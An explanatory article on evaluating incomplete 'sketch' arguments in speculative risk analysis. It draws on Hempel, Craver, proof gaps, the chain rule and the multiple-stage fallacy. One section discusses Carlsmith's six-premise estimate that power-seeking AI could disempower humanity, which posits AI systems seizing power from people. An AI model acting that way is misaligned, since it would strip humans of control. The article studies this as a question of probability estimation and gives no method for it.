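# How to evaluate sketch arguments with unfilled premises in speculative risk analysis

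## What is a sketch argument, and how does it differ from a proof?

A sketch argument shows a route to its conclusion but leaves some of the premises it needs unfilled. An unfilled premise is unstated, too vague to assess, or unsupported. Sketch arguments are common in reasoning about catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no past cases to count. During the Second World War, physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Today some researchers argue that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Each worry began when someone saw a path to disaster from things known or suspected, with most of the details still missing. Speculative risk analysis is the attempt to decide how much confidence an argument deserves while it is still incomplete.

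In logic, an argument is a set of claims, the premises, offered in support of another claim, the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Validity concerns only this link, so an argument can be valid even when its premises and conclusion are false, as in "all whales are fish, all fish have feathers, so all whales have feathers." A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is true as well.

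Hardly anyone can show that an argument about the future is sound, so degrees of confidence have to come in. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The conditional probability of C given A, which textbooks write as P(C | A), is the credence that C deserves on the supposition that A is true:

P(C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A)

Suppose a county has 200 bridges, 20 of them have cracked girders, and 5 of those 20 fail within ten years. For a bridge picked at random, the probability of a crack is 0.1 and the probability of a crack followed by failure is 0.025, so the probability of failure given a crack is 0.025/0.1 = 0.25. Similarly, the probability of an argument's conclusion given all its premises is 1 if the argument is valid, and can be anywhere from 0 to 1 if it is invalid.

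Now take this argument, a crude relative of a worry that people have raised about real particle colliders:

> A new machine may make particles never made on Earth. Some particles might be dangerous. So the machine might destroy the Earth.

The argument is not valid, because both premises could be true of a machine whose own particles are all harmless. It still has some content, since anyone who hears it can see roughly what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold, and could start checking whether it is true.

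### Explanation sketches

The idea of an argument in outline comes from the theory of explanation. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel was the principal proponent of the "covering law" theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Hempel*. On that theory, to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected, given particular facts and general laws. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel borrows an example from John Dewey, who was washing dishes when he saw soap bubbles swell out from under upturned tumblers and then shrink back. The tumblers, hot from the suds, had trapped cool air against the plate. The air warmed and expanded, and later cooled. The swelling and shrinking can be deduced from these facts together with the gas laws and a few other laws about heat and the elasticity of soap films.

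Historians rarely supply any laws in their explanations. In "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942), Hempel held that they typically offer an explanation sketch, which is a more or less vague indication of the relevant laws and starting conditions. In a passage that Newman quotes in *Explanation Sketches* (1965), Hempel wrote that a sketch "needs 'filling out'", and that this takes "further empirical research for which the sketch suggests the direction".

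By 1965 Hempel had distinguished the sketch from milder kinds of incomplete explanation. "The butter melted because someone put it in a hot frying pan" is elliptical because the speaker leaves out a law that everyone takes for granted and could state on request. Hempel calls this incompleteness rather harmless. A partial explanation has a worse fault, and his example is Freud's account of a slip of the pen. Freud had written "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct September date, and he traced the slip to a wish that a patient due in October had already come. Even if we grant the wish and a general law that slips express wishes, they imply only that Freud would make some slip expressing that wish. They don't explain the particular slip he made, although he claimed they did.

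The particle argument has the same fault. Even if both premises are true and the dangerous particles are among those the machine makes, it follows only that the machine might do some harm. Destroying the Earth is one specific harm among many, and the premises give no reason to expect that harm rather than another.

For Hempel, an explanation sketch is less explicit and specific than an elliptical or partial explanation, but it outlines something that people might gradually develop into an argument they could test against evidence. He offers no strict rule for telling a sketch from an ellipsis or from a plain fallacy. Telling them apart takes "judicious interpretation" and depends on what the speaker and the audience already know. The same three sentences about particles might be an ellipsis among physicists who share a worked-out theory, but fall well short of one when they come from a stranger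 on a train.

Hempel also argues that an account doesn't have to explain every fact it invokes, since that would require an infinite regress of explanations, which nobody can supply. A critic can still fairly demand evidence for the unexplained facts, because a fundamental principle may lack any deeper explanation and still have passed many tests. Likewise, a sketch argument may rest on premises it doesn't explain, provided that there is evidence for them.

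Hempel's cases differ from risk arguments in an important way. Someone who asks why the bubbles grew already accepts that they grew. Hempel distinguishes such questions from requests for reasons to believe a claim whose truth is still open, and an argument about a future catastrophe answers a request of the second kind. A revolution still happened even if a historian's account of it has many gaps, but when an argument for a coming catastrophe has many gaps, there may be nothing else to support its conclusion.

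### What it takes to complete a sketch

Philosophers soon disagreed about what filling out a sketch would involve. Michael Scriven, a critic of Hempel, took it to mean adding starting conditions until the full set entails the event, which amounts to finding a law that connects those conditions with the event as the historian described it. *Newman and Explanation-Sketches* (1967) reports his complaint that when people try this on historical explanations, the law they find is very often either false or trivial. Suppose a historian writes that a town rioted because the price of bread doubled. The law "towns riot whenever the price of bread doubles" is false, and adding "and everything else needed for a riot is present" makes it true but trivial.

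Fred Newman thought this reading of Hempel excusable but unsympathetic. On Hempel's account, as the 1967 note presents it, the laws that complete a sketch need not describe the event in the sketch's own terms. It is enough if some laws and conditions together explain the event under another description. For the riot, the laws might be generalizations about hungry individuals, crowds and the number of constables on duty, none of which use the word "riot".

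The particle argument shows why the disagreement matters in practice. Scriven's way of completing it offers two candidate premises. "Whenever a machine makes a dangerous particle, the Earth is destroyed" is false on any ordinary meaning of "dangerous", and "whenever a machine makes a particle of the Earth-destroying sort, the Earth is destroyed" is trivial. Newman's way replaces the word "dangerous" with the particle's mass, charge, lifetime and interactions with ordinary matter, which physical laws cover. So if a sketch resists completion in its own vocabulary, it may still be possible to complete it in a better one, and a critic who has tried only its own vocabulary hasn't yet shown that it is hopeless. But somebody must show that the new description still fits the event people were worried about, so Newman's article includes criteria for when two descriptions describe the same event.

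Another proposal is to complete historical explanations with "normic" laws, which hold normally but not always. Schumann (2019), in *Can Normic Laws Save Hempel's Model of Historical Explanation?*, attributes the proposal to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz and argues against it. Normic laws are appealing for risk arguments because "particles of this type normally decay at once" may be the most anyone can honestly claim. But such laws allow exceptions, and an argument about catastrophe is usually about the exception.

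### Mechanism sketches

Explanations in biology and neuroscience often describe a mechanism: a set of parts, what the parts do, and how their organization produces the result. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, describes models that sketch an explanation but leave crucial details unspecified or hidden behind "filler terms" such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce" and "process". Each term indicates that some activity occurs at a certain point without specifying which activity.

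Craver accepts a filler term that openly marks work still to do, or one that any specialist could replace with the details on request, as a biologist could with "coding" in talk about DNA. But if "encode" stands for a process nobody knows, and people forget that the word was provisional, they get an illusion of understanding. Neuroscientists use "boxologists" as an insult for colleagues whose diagrams consist of labelled boxes with unknown contents.

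A model can predict accurately and still leave out the mechanism behind what it predicts. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre, based on the giant axon of the squid. The model predicts many electrical features of neurons in many species. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that it did not explain the pulse, and Craver argues that they were right because the mechanism was still missing. Other researchers found it piece by piece over the following decades.

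Craver draws a second distinction, between how-possibly and how-actually models. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the result if they existed and were arranged in that way. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply like that. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that really produce the result. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) treats completeness and fit with the real mechanism as separate scales for judging a model, which is just as useful for catastrophe stories. Someone could write forty pages on how a strange particle sinks to the centre of the Earth and consumes it from within, with a date for every stage. The story would be far more complete, but it would still be a how-possibly story until there was evidence that such a particle exists.

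For this reason, "filling in" a premise has to mean both stating it exactly and giving evidence for it. A writer can do either without the other.

### Five kinds of gap

A gap is any place where an argument lacks something it needs. The particle argument is short, but it contains at least five kinds.

| Kind of gap | Where it lies in the particle argument | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated premise | Nothing connects the particles the machine makes with the particles that might be dangerous | The claim that this machine can make particles of a dangerous type, with evidence |
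| Vague term | "Dangerous" covers everything from a burn on a technician's hand to the loss of a planet | A stated level of harm, kept the same throughout |
| Placeholder for a mechanism | "Destroy" names an outcome and no process | An account of how a single particle comes to affect a planet's worth of matter |
| Stated but unsupported premise | "May make particles never made on Earth" is clear enough, but comes with no evidence | A calculation of the energies the machine reaches and the particles these allow |
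| Unexamined alternative | The particles may fall apart at once and do nothing | Reasons to think that they last long enough to matter |

These kinds of gap can overlap. "Might" in the conclusion is vague because it can mean "nobody has ruled it out" or "there is a real chance of it", and an argument that starts with one meaning and ends with the other also lacks a premise to connect them. A careful reader can find most gaps from the wording alone. An unexamined alternative is harder to find because nothing in the text points to it. Every sentence may be clear and well supported, and the conclusion may still fail for a reason the speaker never considered. Finding the alternative takes knowledge of the subject, and often someone who wants the argument to fail.

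Of the five, logicians have given the most attention to unstated premises, and they call an argument with one an enthymeme. *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?* (Grennan, 1994) gives a standard textbook example: "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal." Textbooks add the premise "all men are mortal", which makes the argument valid. People often leave out such premises in ordinary talk, and a missing premise doesn't prove that the reasoning is bad. *Don't worry, be gappy!* (Paglieri, 2016) argues that the gaps in many supposed fallacies are typically unproblematic, and no worse than those in enthymemes generally.

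The usual advice is to reconstruct the argument charitably, which means supplying the most reasonable premise the speaker could plausibly have meant. Everybody supplies the same premise for the Elvis argument, but sympathetic listeners will fill in the particle argument differently. One will think of a particle that turns ordinary matter into more of itself, another of a very small black hole, and a third of something that merely irradiates the building. Each has improved the argument by adding a premise, and how good the result is depends on what that listener knows. Charity is a fair way to find out whether an argument is worth pursuing, but it becomes misleading when the speaker gets credit for the listener's premise, because a vague remark is then treated as the best theory anybody could read into it.

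### Gaps in mathematical proofs

The proofs that practising mathematicians write have gaps. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane: "In practice, a proof is a sketch". On Mac Lane's view, the sketch is detailed enough for a routine translation into a formal derivation, in which every step follows a fixed rule of logic. Hamami doubts that the translation is routine. Some mathematicians now write formal derivations that a computer can check, and their experience suggests that translating an ordinary proof is almost never routine.

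The best-known short proof in mathematics, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, has gaps of this sort when people give it in its usual quick form:

> Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Some prime divides the result, and that prime cannot be on the list. So no finite list contains every prime.

Two steps are missing. The first is that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. The second is why the new prime cannot be on the list. Every prime on the list divides the product, so if one also divided the product plus 1, it would divide their difference, which is 1, and no prime divides 1.

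Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguished three kinds of gap, whose definitions Hamami quotes. A mathematician leaves an enthymematic gap when he does not state every step he has in mind, as with the two steps above. He leaves an untraversed gap when he has not tried to verify directly that each step follows from earlier ones by a basic inference, for example if he accepts on trust that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor. An inferential gap is more serious because the sequence of steps he has in mind is not a proof. For instance, students often wrongly believe that the product plus 1 must itself be prime, but 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. Hamami describes the three gaps as failures of communication, performance and evaluation respectively.

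Written proofs and sketch arguments about risk both have gaps, so counting the gaps will not tell them apart. The gaps in the primes sketch are harmless because any competent mathematician could fill them within minutes, with the same steps or equivalent ones, and anyone who doubts those steps can check them without trusting the person who supplied them. Mathematicians' refereeing practices also limit how many intentional gaps of certain kinds reach print, according to the interviews in Andersen's *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020).

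Mathematical arguments can also have gaps that cannot be filled, as in Hempel's example of the various attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates. Standards of rigor also change. Euclid read some steps off his diagrams, and for about two thousand years knowledgeable people regarded his geometry as the most rigorous reasoning available. Modern mathematicians see those steps as gaps, which Hamami adds to Fallis's list as "rigorization gaps". Philosophers also disagree about what makes an informal proof rigorous, and *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof* (Tanswell 2024) defends the view that several different models each capture part of it. Still, when two mathematicians disagree about whether a step holds, they generally know what would settle the matter.

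### Empirical premises and defeasible reasoning

Risk arguments lack that reassurance for two reasons. The first is that their missing premises are empirical. A student can fill the gaps in the primes sketch by reasoning alone, but filling the gaps in the particle argument requires finding out which particles exist, how long they last and what they do to matter. Experts may have no agreed facts from which to answer these questions, and two of them may fill the same gap with incompatible claims. The most direct way to get the evidence may even be to switch on the machine whose safety is in question.

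The reasoning is also defeasible, meaning that the premises may give good reason to accept the conclusion, but further information may take that reason away without showing any premise to be false. In a valid argument, as Hempel notes, the premises still entail the conclusion however much evidence is added to them. For example, learning about the history of arithmetic or the honesty of a proof's author cannot weaken the inference from the steps of a correct proof to the conclusion that there are infinitely many primes.

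Probabilistic arguments lack this stability. Hempel gives an example of two such arguments whose premises are all true but whose conclusions contradict each other. A system passes from state to state in successive periods. Its state in the first period, together with a true statistical law, gives a probability of 0.99 that it will be in a certain state in the third. Its state in the second period, together with another true law, gives a probability of 1 that it will *not* be in that state in the third. Anyone who had heard only the first argument would have been confident and wrong. Hempel therefore requires such arguments to use all the relevant information available. The first argument fails this requirement because it leaves out the system's state in the second period.

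The conclusion of the particle argument can also change back and forth as premises are added. Suppose its gaps have good answers, so that the machine does make a new type of particle that would, if it lasted, convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Adding the premise that every particle of this type falls apart within a billionth of a second removes the reason for alarm, even though the earlier premises still stand. Adding that one of the fragments is stable and converts matter just as well restores it. Each addition is a defeater, a fact that breaks a step of the argument as it stood or overturns its conclusion. Someone who has found every stated premise true must therefore still ask what else is true, and no list of premises can settle that question. Engineers face the same question when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated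 use.

Doctors and weather forecasters depend on defeasible reasoning every day. It needs a different kind of checking than a proof does, but it is not a defective kind of proof. Hempel likewise refused to treat statistical explanations as failed deductions, because he considered them an important type of explanation in their own right.

### Why an added premise does not add support

Someone who wants a risk argument to look like a proof can always make it valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, then the conclusion is true". For the particle argument, the added premise would be "If a new machine may make particles never made on Earth, and some particles might be dangerous, then the machine might destroy the Earth." The argument would then be valid, but nobody would have learned anything about particles.

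Grennan explains the oddity by arguing that anyone who offers an argument already implies an inference claim, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. In his view, a premise such as "all men are mortal" supports this claim and is not a missing piece of the argument about Elvis. Scriven had argued similarly against Hempel by distinguishing an explanation from its justification, a distinction that *Explanations and their Justifications* (1961) tried to counter. Whichever label we use, "all men are mortal" gives the inference claim some support, because there is an enormous record of men dying, whereas writing out the inference claim itself as a premise adds none.

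Probability makes the point exact. Let A stand for the original premises taken together, C for the conclusion, and "if A then C" for the added premise, which logicians usually read as "either A is false or C is true". The repaired argument has premises A and "if A then C". Both are true in exactly the cases where A and C are both true, so

P(A and (if A then C)) = P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A)

The right-hand side contains only the probability of the premises and the probability of the conclusion if they hold, and a reader already needed both to judge the original, invalid argument. The uncertainty about the step from premises to conclusion is now uncertainty about a premise, and it is just as large.

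Scoring each premise separately and multiplying the results can greatly overstate a risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that A is "the machine makes particles of an unknown type", with a credence of 0.5, and C is "the machine destroys the Earth", with a probability of 0.001 given A. The probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.0005. The added premise, "either A is false or C is true", holds whenever A is false (0.5) and also when A and C are both true (0.0005), so its probability by itself is 0.5005. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5005 gives about 0.25, which is roughly five hundred times too high. The correct factor is the probability of the added premise given A, which is 0.001.

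Added premises are useful when they are specific. "This machine can make a particle that is stable, carries no charge and converts the nuclei it meets" may be false, but a physicist knows how to test it. Even then, a valid version of the argument usually needs one more premise, that nothing else interferes. Hempel observes that when astronomers predict where the planets will be in a month, they assume that no outside body will disturb the system, and they do not derive this from their laws. Centuries of observation without such a disturbance support their assumption. A machine that has never run has no such record, and the premise that nothing else interferes then rules out every alternative that nobody has examined.

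## How do uncertain and unstated premises combine?

An argument is conjunctive if it needs all of its premises to be true to reach its conclusion. Most stories about catastrophes work this way. In the particle argument, the machine has to make the dangerous particle, the particle has to last, and it has to meet enough matter to do harm. The rule for combining these uncertain premises into one credence for the whole story follows from the definition of conditional probability.

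### The chain rule

That definition rearranges to P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A). Now treat "A1 and A2" as a single claim and apply the formula to it and a third premise:

P(A1 and A2 and A3) = P(A1 and A2) × P(A3 | A1 and A2) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × P(A3 | A1 and A2)

Each further premise multiplies the joint probability by that premise's probability given all the premises before it. This is the chain rule, and it holds for any number of premises in any order.

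In the county with 200 bridges, 20 had cracked girders, and 5 of those failed within ten years. Suppose 2 of the 5 had traffic on them when they failed. The chance that a bridge picked at random had cracked girders, failed within ten years and had traffic on it at the time is 20/200 × 5/20 × 2/5. The 20s and the 5s cancel, which leaves 2/200, or 0.01, the same as counting the bridges directly.

The conditions in the formula can be dropped only when the premises are independent, meaning that learning one of them leaves the probability of the others unchanged. Suppose 3 uncracked bridges also failed, so that 8 of the 200 failed in all, a rate of 0.04. Multiplying the 0.1 chance of a crack by this overall rate gives 0.004, but the true chance of a crack followed by failure is 0.025. The product is too small because cracks make failure more likely. When one premise makes another less likely,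 as with the premise added to the particle argument, dropping the conditions gives too large a number.

### Adams's bound

Often a reader has a credence for each premise but does not know how the premises depend on one another. A theorem associated with the logician Ernest Adams still limits how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be. Adams and Levine (1975) define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false, and state that the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. This is because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

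So a valid argument with ten premises, each with a probability of 0.99, has a conclusion with a probability of at least 0.90, whether or not the premises are independent. But small uncertainties add up over many premises. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the claim that any given ticket will lose has a probability of 0.999. Together, the 1,000 claims entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Their uncertainties sum to exactly 1, so the theorem allows the conclusion to have a probability of 0.

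The bound is useful when an argument's premises are nearly certain, but few arguments about unprecedented catastrophes have such premises. Three premises with a probability of 0.6 each have an uncertainty of 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the conclusion. The probability that all three are true could be as high as 0.6, if they are always true or false together. It is 0.216 if they are independent, and it could be 0 if at least one is always false.

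The bound also applies only to valid arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of inferring that all swans are white from a thousand premises, each stating that one swan is white. The conclusion could be false even if every premise were certain.

### Other routes to the conclusion

The chain rule gives the probability that all the premises are true, and the conclusion may be true even if they aren't. Let A stand for all the premises together:

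P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

The last factor is the residual probability, the probability that the conclusion is true given that the argument for it fails. If the argument is valid, P(C | A) is 1 and the first term is the product from the chain rule. The second term cannot be negative, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion.

Suppose an engineer argues that a harbour town will flood this winter because a storm will arrive at high tide and break a weak section of the sea wall. The probabilities of her premises multiply to 0.1. If any premise fails, there is still a 0.05 probability that the river will flood the town. The probability of a flood is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. If a colleague proves that the wall is sound, he refutes her argument, but the townspeople should lower their credence only to 0.05.

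### Dwindling probabilities

In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga used the chain rule to criticize some Christian thinkers' attempts to establish the central doctrines of their religion from historical evidence. They argue from general background knowledge that God exists, and then through further claims to the resurrection of Jesus and the truth of the doctrines. Plantinga objected that the probabilities dwindle as the claims accumulate. For example, if each of six claims has a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the probability that all six are true is only 0.53. The later claims also can't be more probable than God's existence, since none of them can be true unless God exists.

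Richard Swinburne, one of Plantinga's targets, replied in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* that the product covers only one route to the conclusion and that the probabilities of the other routes have to be added, as in the example of the sea wall and the river.

Timothy McGrew (2004) replied in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* that Plantinga had misunderstood how the historical argument works. As William Lane Craig explains it in *Problem of dwindling probabilities*, Plantinga does not hold the evidence constant as he adds hypotheses. He judges the probability of God's existence on background knowledge alone, then treats that probability as an upper limit for claims that the historical evidence is supposed to support. But evidence for a later claim in a chain can also support the earlier claims it requires.

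A non-theological example shows how large the effect can be. A night guard thinks there is a 0.01 chance that somebody is inside a locked office building, and a 0.1 chance that such a person would be a burglar, so his credence in a burglar is 0.001. Then he sees what looks like a torch beam moving behind an upstairs window. The chance of seeing this is 0.5 if there is a burglar, 0.01 if somebody else is inside, and 0.00001 if the building is empty and the light is a reflection. The probability of a burglar is now about 0.83, and the probability that somebody is inside is about 0.98. The chain rule still holds, since the probability that a person inside is a burglar has risen to about 0.85, and 0.98 × 0.85 is about 0.83. But the guard's old figure of 0.01 for "somebody is inside" is no longer an upper limit on the chance of a burglar.

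Plantinga answered in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and McGrew and Lydia McGrew responded with *On the historical argument* (2006). Craig, who himself defends the historical case, reports that Plantinga accepted McGrew's analysis. Both sides could accept the chain rule, but McGrew's point adds the condition that every factor must be estimated from the same total evidence. Someone who estimates the probability of a risk argument's first premise before reading the evidence for the fourth may set it too low.

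### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known product of this kind in the debate about artificial intelligence is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the worry that AI systems will seize power from humanity by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a credence, assuming the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same premises to 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Carlsmith gives their median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

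| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters' median, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's product is about 5%. He calls it a lower bound, because AI systems could cause such a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for those cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in several factors can double a product of six, and raising his first five figures to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46% would double his. When Carlsmith used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and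 he warned readers to treat all the numbers as tentative.

The table also shows where the two sets of estimates diverge, which a single overall probability from each side would not. The superforecasters' cumulative probability is twice Carlsmith's after three premises but about a tenth of his after five.

The forecasters' overall estimate that all six premises are true was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians. The forecasters could all be consistent and still produce this gap, because a product of medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people judge two premises and give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and 0.3 and 0.3. The median for each premise is 0.3, so the product of the medians is 0.09. Multiplying each person's two figures gives 0.27, 0.27 and 0.09, which have a median of 0.27.

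*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* lists the probabilities given by about a dozen other people whom Open Philanthropy had earlier asked for reviews. The philosopher David Thorstad's overall figure was 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave more than 77%, nearly four million times as much. Thorstad's figure is so low mostly because he gave two of the premises 0.1% and 0.5%. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. For both to be right, the residual probability would have to be about 38%. Alternatively, he may have trusted his direct judgment more than his six separate ones, and he did raise a general worry about multiplying stages.

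### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticises people who list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply them to get a small number. He thinks this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that then happen.

His main example is a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put the nomination at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a longer account of the idea, says that the low forecast in August may have been reasonable.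 It says the likelier mistake was the claim that, even if Trump won four stages, he would have no better than even odds at each of the others.

One election is weak evidence against a method, particularly when the critic picks it after the result. Traders in March also knew the delegate count and which rivals remained, in addition to knowing that Trump had passed four stages. But the example does contain three errors that people make when they multiply probabilities, and each has a different remedy.

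One error is failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages. Suppose one crate of fireworks is all good and another is all duds, and somebody picks a crate at random and lights ten fireworks from it. The chance that all ten work is 0.5, because if the first one works, they all will. Multiplying the ten individual chances of 0.5 would wrongly give about 0.001.

When someone is unsure which of two theories of the world is true, it is easy to overlook how one stage of a disaster changes the probability of the next. Suppose she divides her credence equally between an optimistic view, on which each of four stages has a probability of 0.2, and a pessimistic view, on which each has a probability of 0.9. Her average for any stage is 0.55, and multiplying four of these averages gives 0.09. But each stage that occurs is evidence for the pessimistic view, so her conditional probabilities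 should rise from 0.55 for the first stage to 0.77, 0.87 and 0.89 for the others, which multiply to 0.33. Even someone who knows about conditional probability, as Silver did, can make this mistake, because it is hard to imagine a surprising event vividly enough to revise one's beliefs as far as the event itself would.

Something similar may happen with Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' estimates are positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of his six premises, so reviewers who gave a high figure for one premise tended to give a high figure for the other. A reviewer's general outlook, for instance on how well institutions respond to danger, may influence several answers. If so, a reader who supposes that the first four premises have come true should also suppose that the pessimists have been right four times, and give more weight to their view of the fifth. The evidence is weak, because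 there were few reviewers and the 15 correlations are not independent. Correlation across reviewers also doesn't show that any particular reviewer failed to condition properly.

A second error is avoiding extreme probabilities. Suppose the right probability for some outcome is 0.9 and a sceptic divides it into 24 steps. A cautious person who gives each step 0.95 ends up with 0.29. To reach 0.9, she would have to give every step about 0.996, which sounds reckless, especially to someone who has read that people are usually overconfident. Yet if the steps are small or have a common cause, 0.996 may well be right for each, given that the earlier ones hold. Her result also depends on how many steps the sceptic chose to list, which doesn't affect how likely the outcome is.

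The third error is treating optional stages as required. Silver's last stage was an "endgame" at the party convention, but Trump collected so many delegates that no fight took place there. If a candidate has a 0.6 chance of avoiding a fight and a 0.5 chance of winning one if it happens, his chance of getting through the stage is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so multiplying by 0.5 gives too low a figure. Similarly, Carlsmith's second premise, that people will have strong incentives to build a certain kind of AI system, may be optional, since he notes that somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity.

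### Hidden conjunctions and long lists of routes

Yudkowsky advises never reasoning in this style. Jeff Kaufman, whose own estimate had been held up as an egregious case, disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had multiplied the chances of everything that must go right for cryonics to work, which would mean future doctors or engineers reviving someone frozen after death. He replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no likely alternative route. He granted that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages fully, and that his first attempt had too many categories of "other" failure, which together came to 75%. But he thought that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating what a plan will take. As an example of the method working, he gave the "conversion funnel", in which a business estimates how many visitors will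 buy something by multiplying the fractions who get past each page. The funnel is a favourable case, though, because the business can count visitors at every stage, whereas nobody has such counts for an unprecedented catastrophe.

Carlsmith also defends decomposition on the grounds that some outcomes really do need many things to happen, which people may miss if they compress the argument into one or two premises or forecast the conclusion directly. Bias in one method of estimating doesn't show that another method is better. As a partial check, he restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as a series of ways for things to go well. He admits that the check is weak, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Good Judgment checked more directly by asking each superforecaster whether the product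 of their separate answers differed from the number they would have given without them. When the two differ, the forecaster at least knows to reconsider one of them.

Disjunctive arguments, which offer several routes to the conclusion and need only one of them, invite the opposite mistake. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the contrast: in a conjunctive model the disaster is at most as probable as its least likely condition, and in a disjunctive model it is at least as probable as its most likely one. The chain rule covers the second kind too, because the disaster fails to happen only if every route fails:

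P(at least one route) = 1 − P(route 1 fails) × P(route 2 fails | route 1 fails) × …

Suppose a writer lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-looking 5% chance. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the correct figure for each route is 0.5%, the total is only about 5%. A motivated pessimist can always add more routes, and people who are reluctant to go below 5% for anything will find any disaster likely once the list is long enough.

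The same dispute can be framed with either catastrophe or survival as the conjunction. Carlsmith asks what would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Soares asks what would all have to go right for humanity to survive, which gives catastrophe many routes. Coherent credences would give the same answer both ways, but people who avoid extreme probabilities get a low risk from the first framing and a high one from the second. Image generators exist because progress on hands, birds, composition and colour came together, though an argument that computers could never make enjoyable pictures might once have listed these as separate problems, all needing solutions. Many real cases are mixed, with a disaster that happens if A and B are both true or if C is. It is then best to multiply the probabilities along each route and combine the results, counting any overlap between routes only once.

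### Bounds for an unfilled premise

All these calculations assume a number for each premise, and a sketch argument has premises that nobody has stated exactly. A reader can seldom give such a premise one probability but can usually give it a range. Let s be the probability that the stated premises are all true, q the probability of the unfilled premise given the stated ones, and r the residual probability. If the completed argument is valid, then

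P(C) = s × q + (1 − s × q) × r

Suppose s is 0.3, q is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9, and r is between 0.01 and 0.1. The result rises whenever q or r rises, so the extremes come from taking both low values and then both high ones:

Lowest: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01 ≈ 0.07

Highest: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.1 ≈ 0.34

The conclusion therefore has a probability between about 0.07 and 0.34. If we know nothing about the unfilled premise and let q range from 0 to 1, the interval widens only to 0.01–0.37, because the stated premises limit how much this route can raise the total.

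Finding evidence about the unfilled premise narrows the range most in this example:

| What somebody establishes | Range for the conclusion | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.07 to 0.34 | 0.27 |
| The residual probability is 0.05 | 0.11 to 0.31 | 0.20 |
| The unfilled premise has a probability of 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.08 |

Settling q narrows the conclusion more than settling the residual probability does, because q started with a range of 0.7 and the residual with a range of only 0.09. That difference outweighs the fact that a change of 0.01 in the residual moves the conclusion about three times as far as the same change in q. If the stated premises are weak, evidence about other routes to the conclusion is more useful. With s at 0.01, nearly all the probability comes from those routes, and the conclusion lies between about 0.01 and 0.11, a range that settling q hardly narrows.

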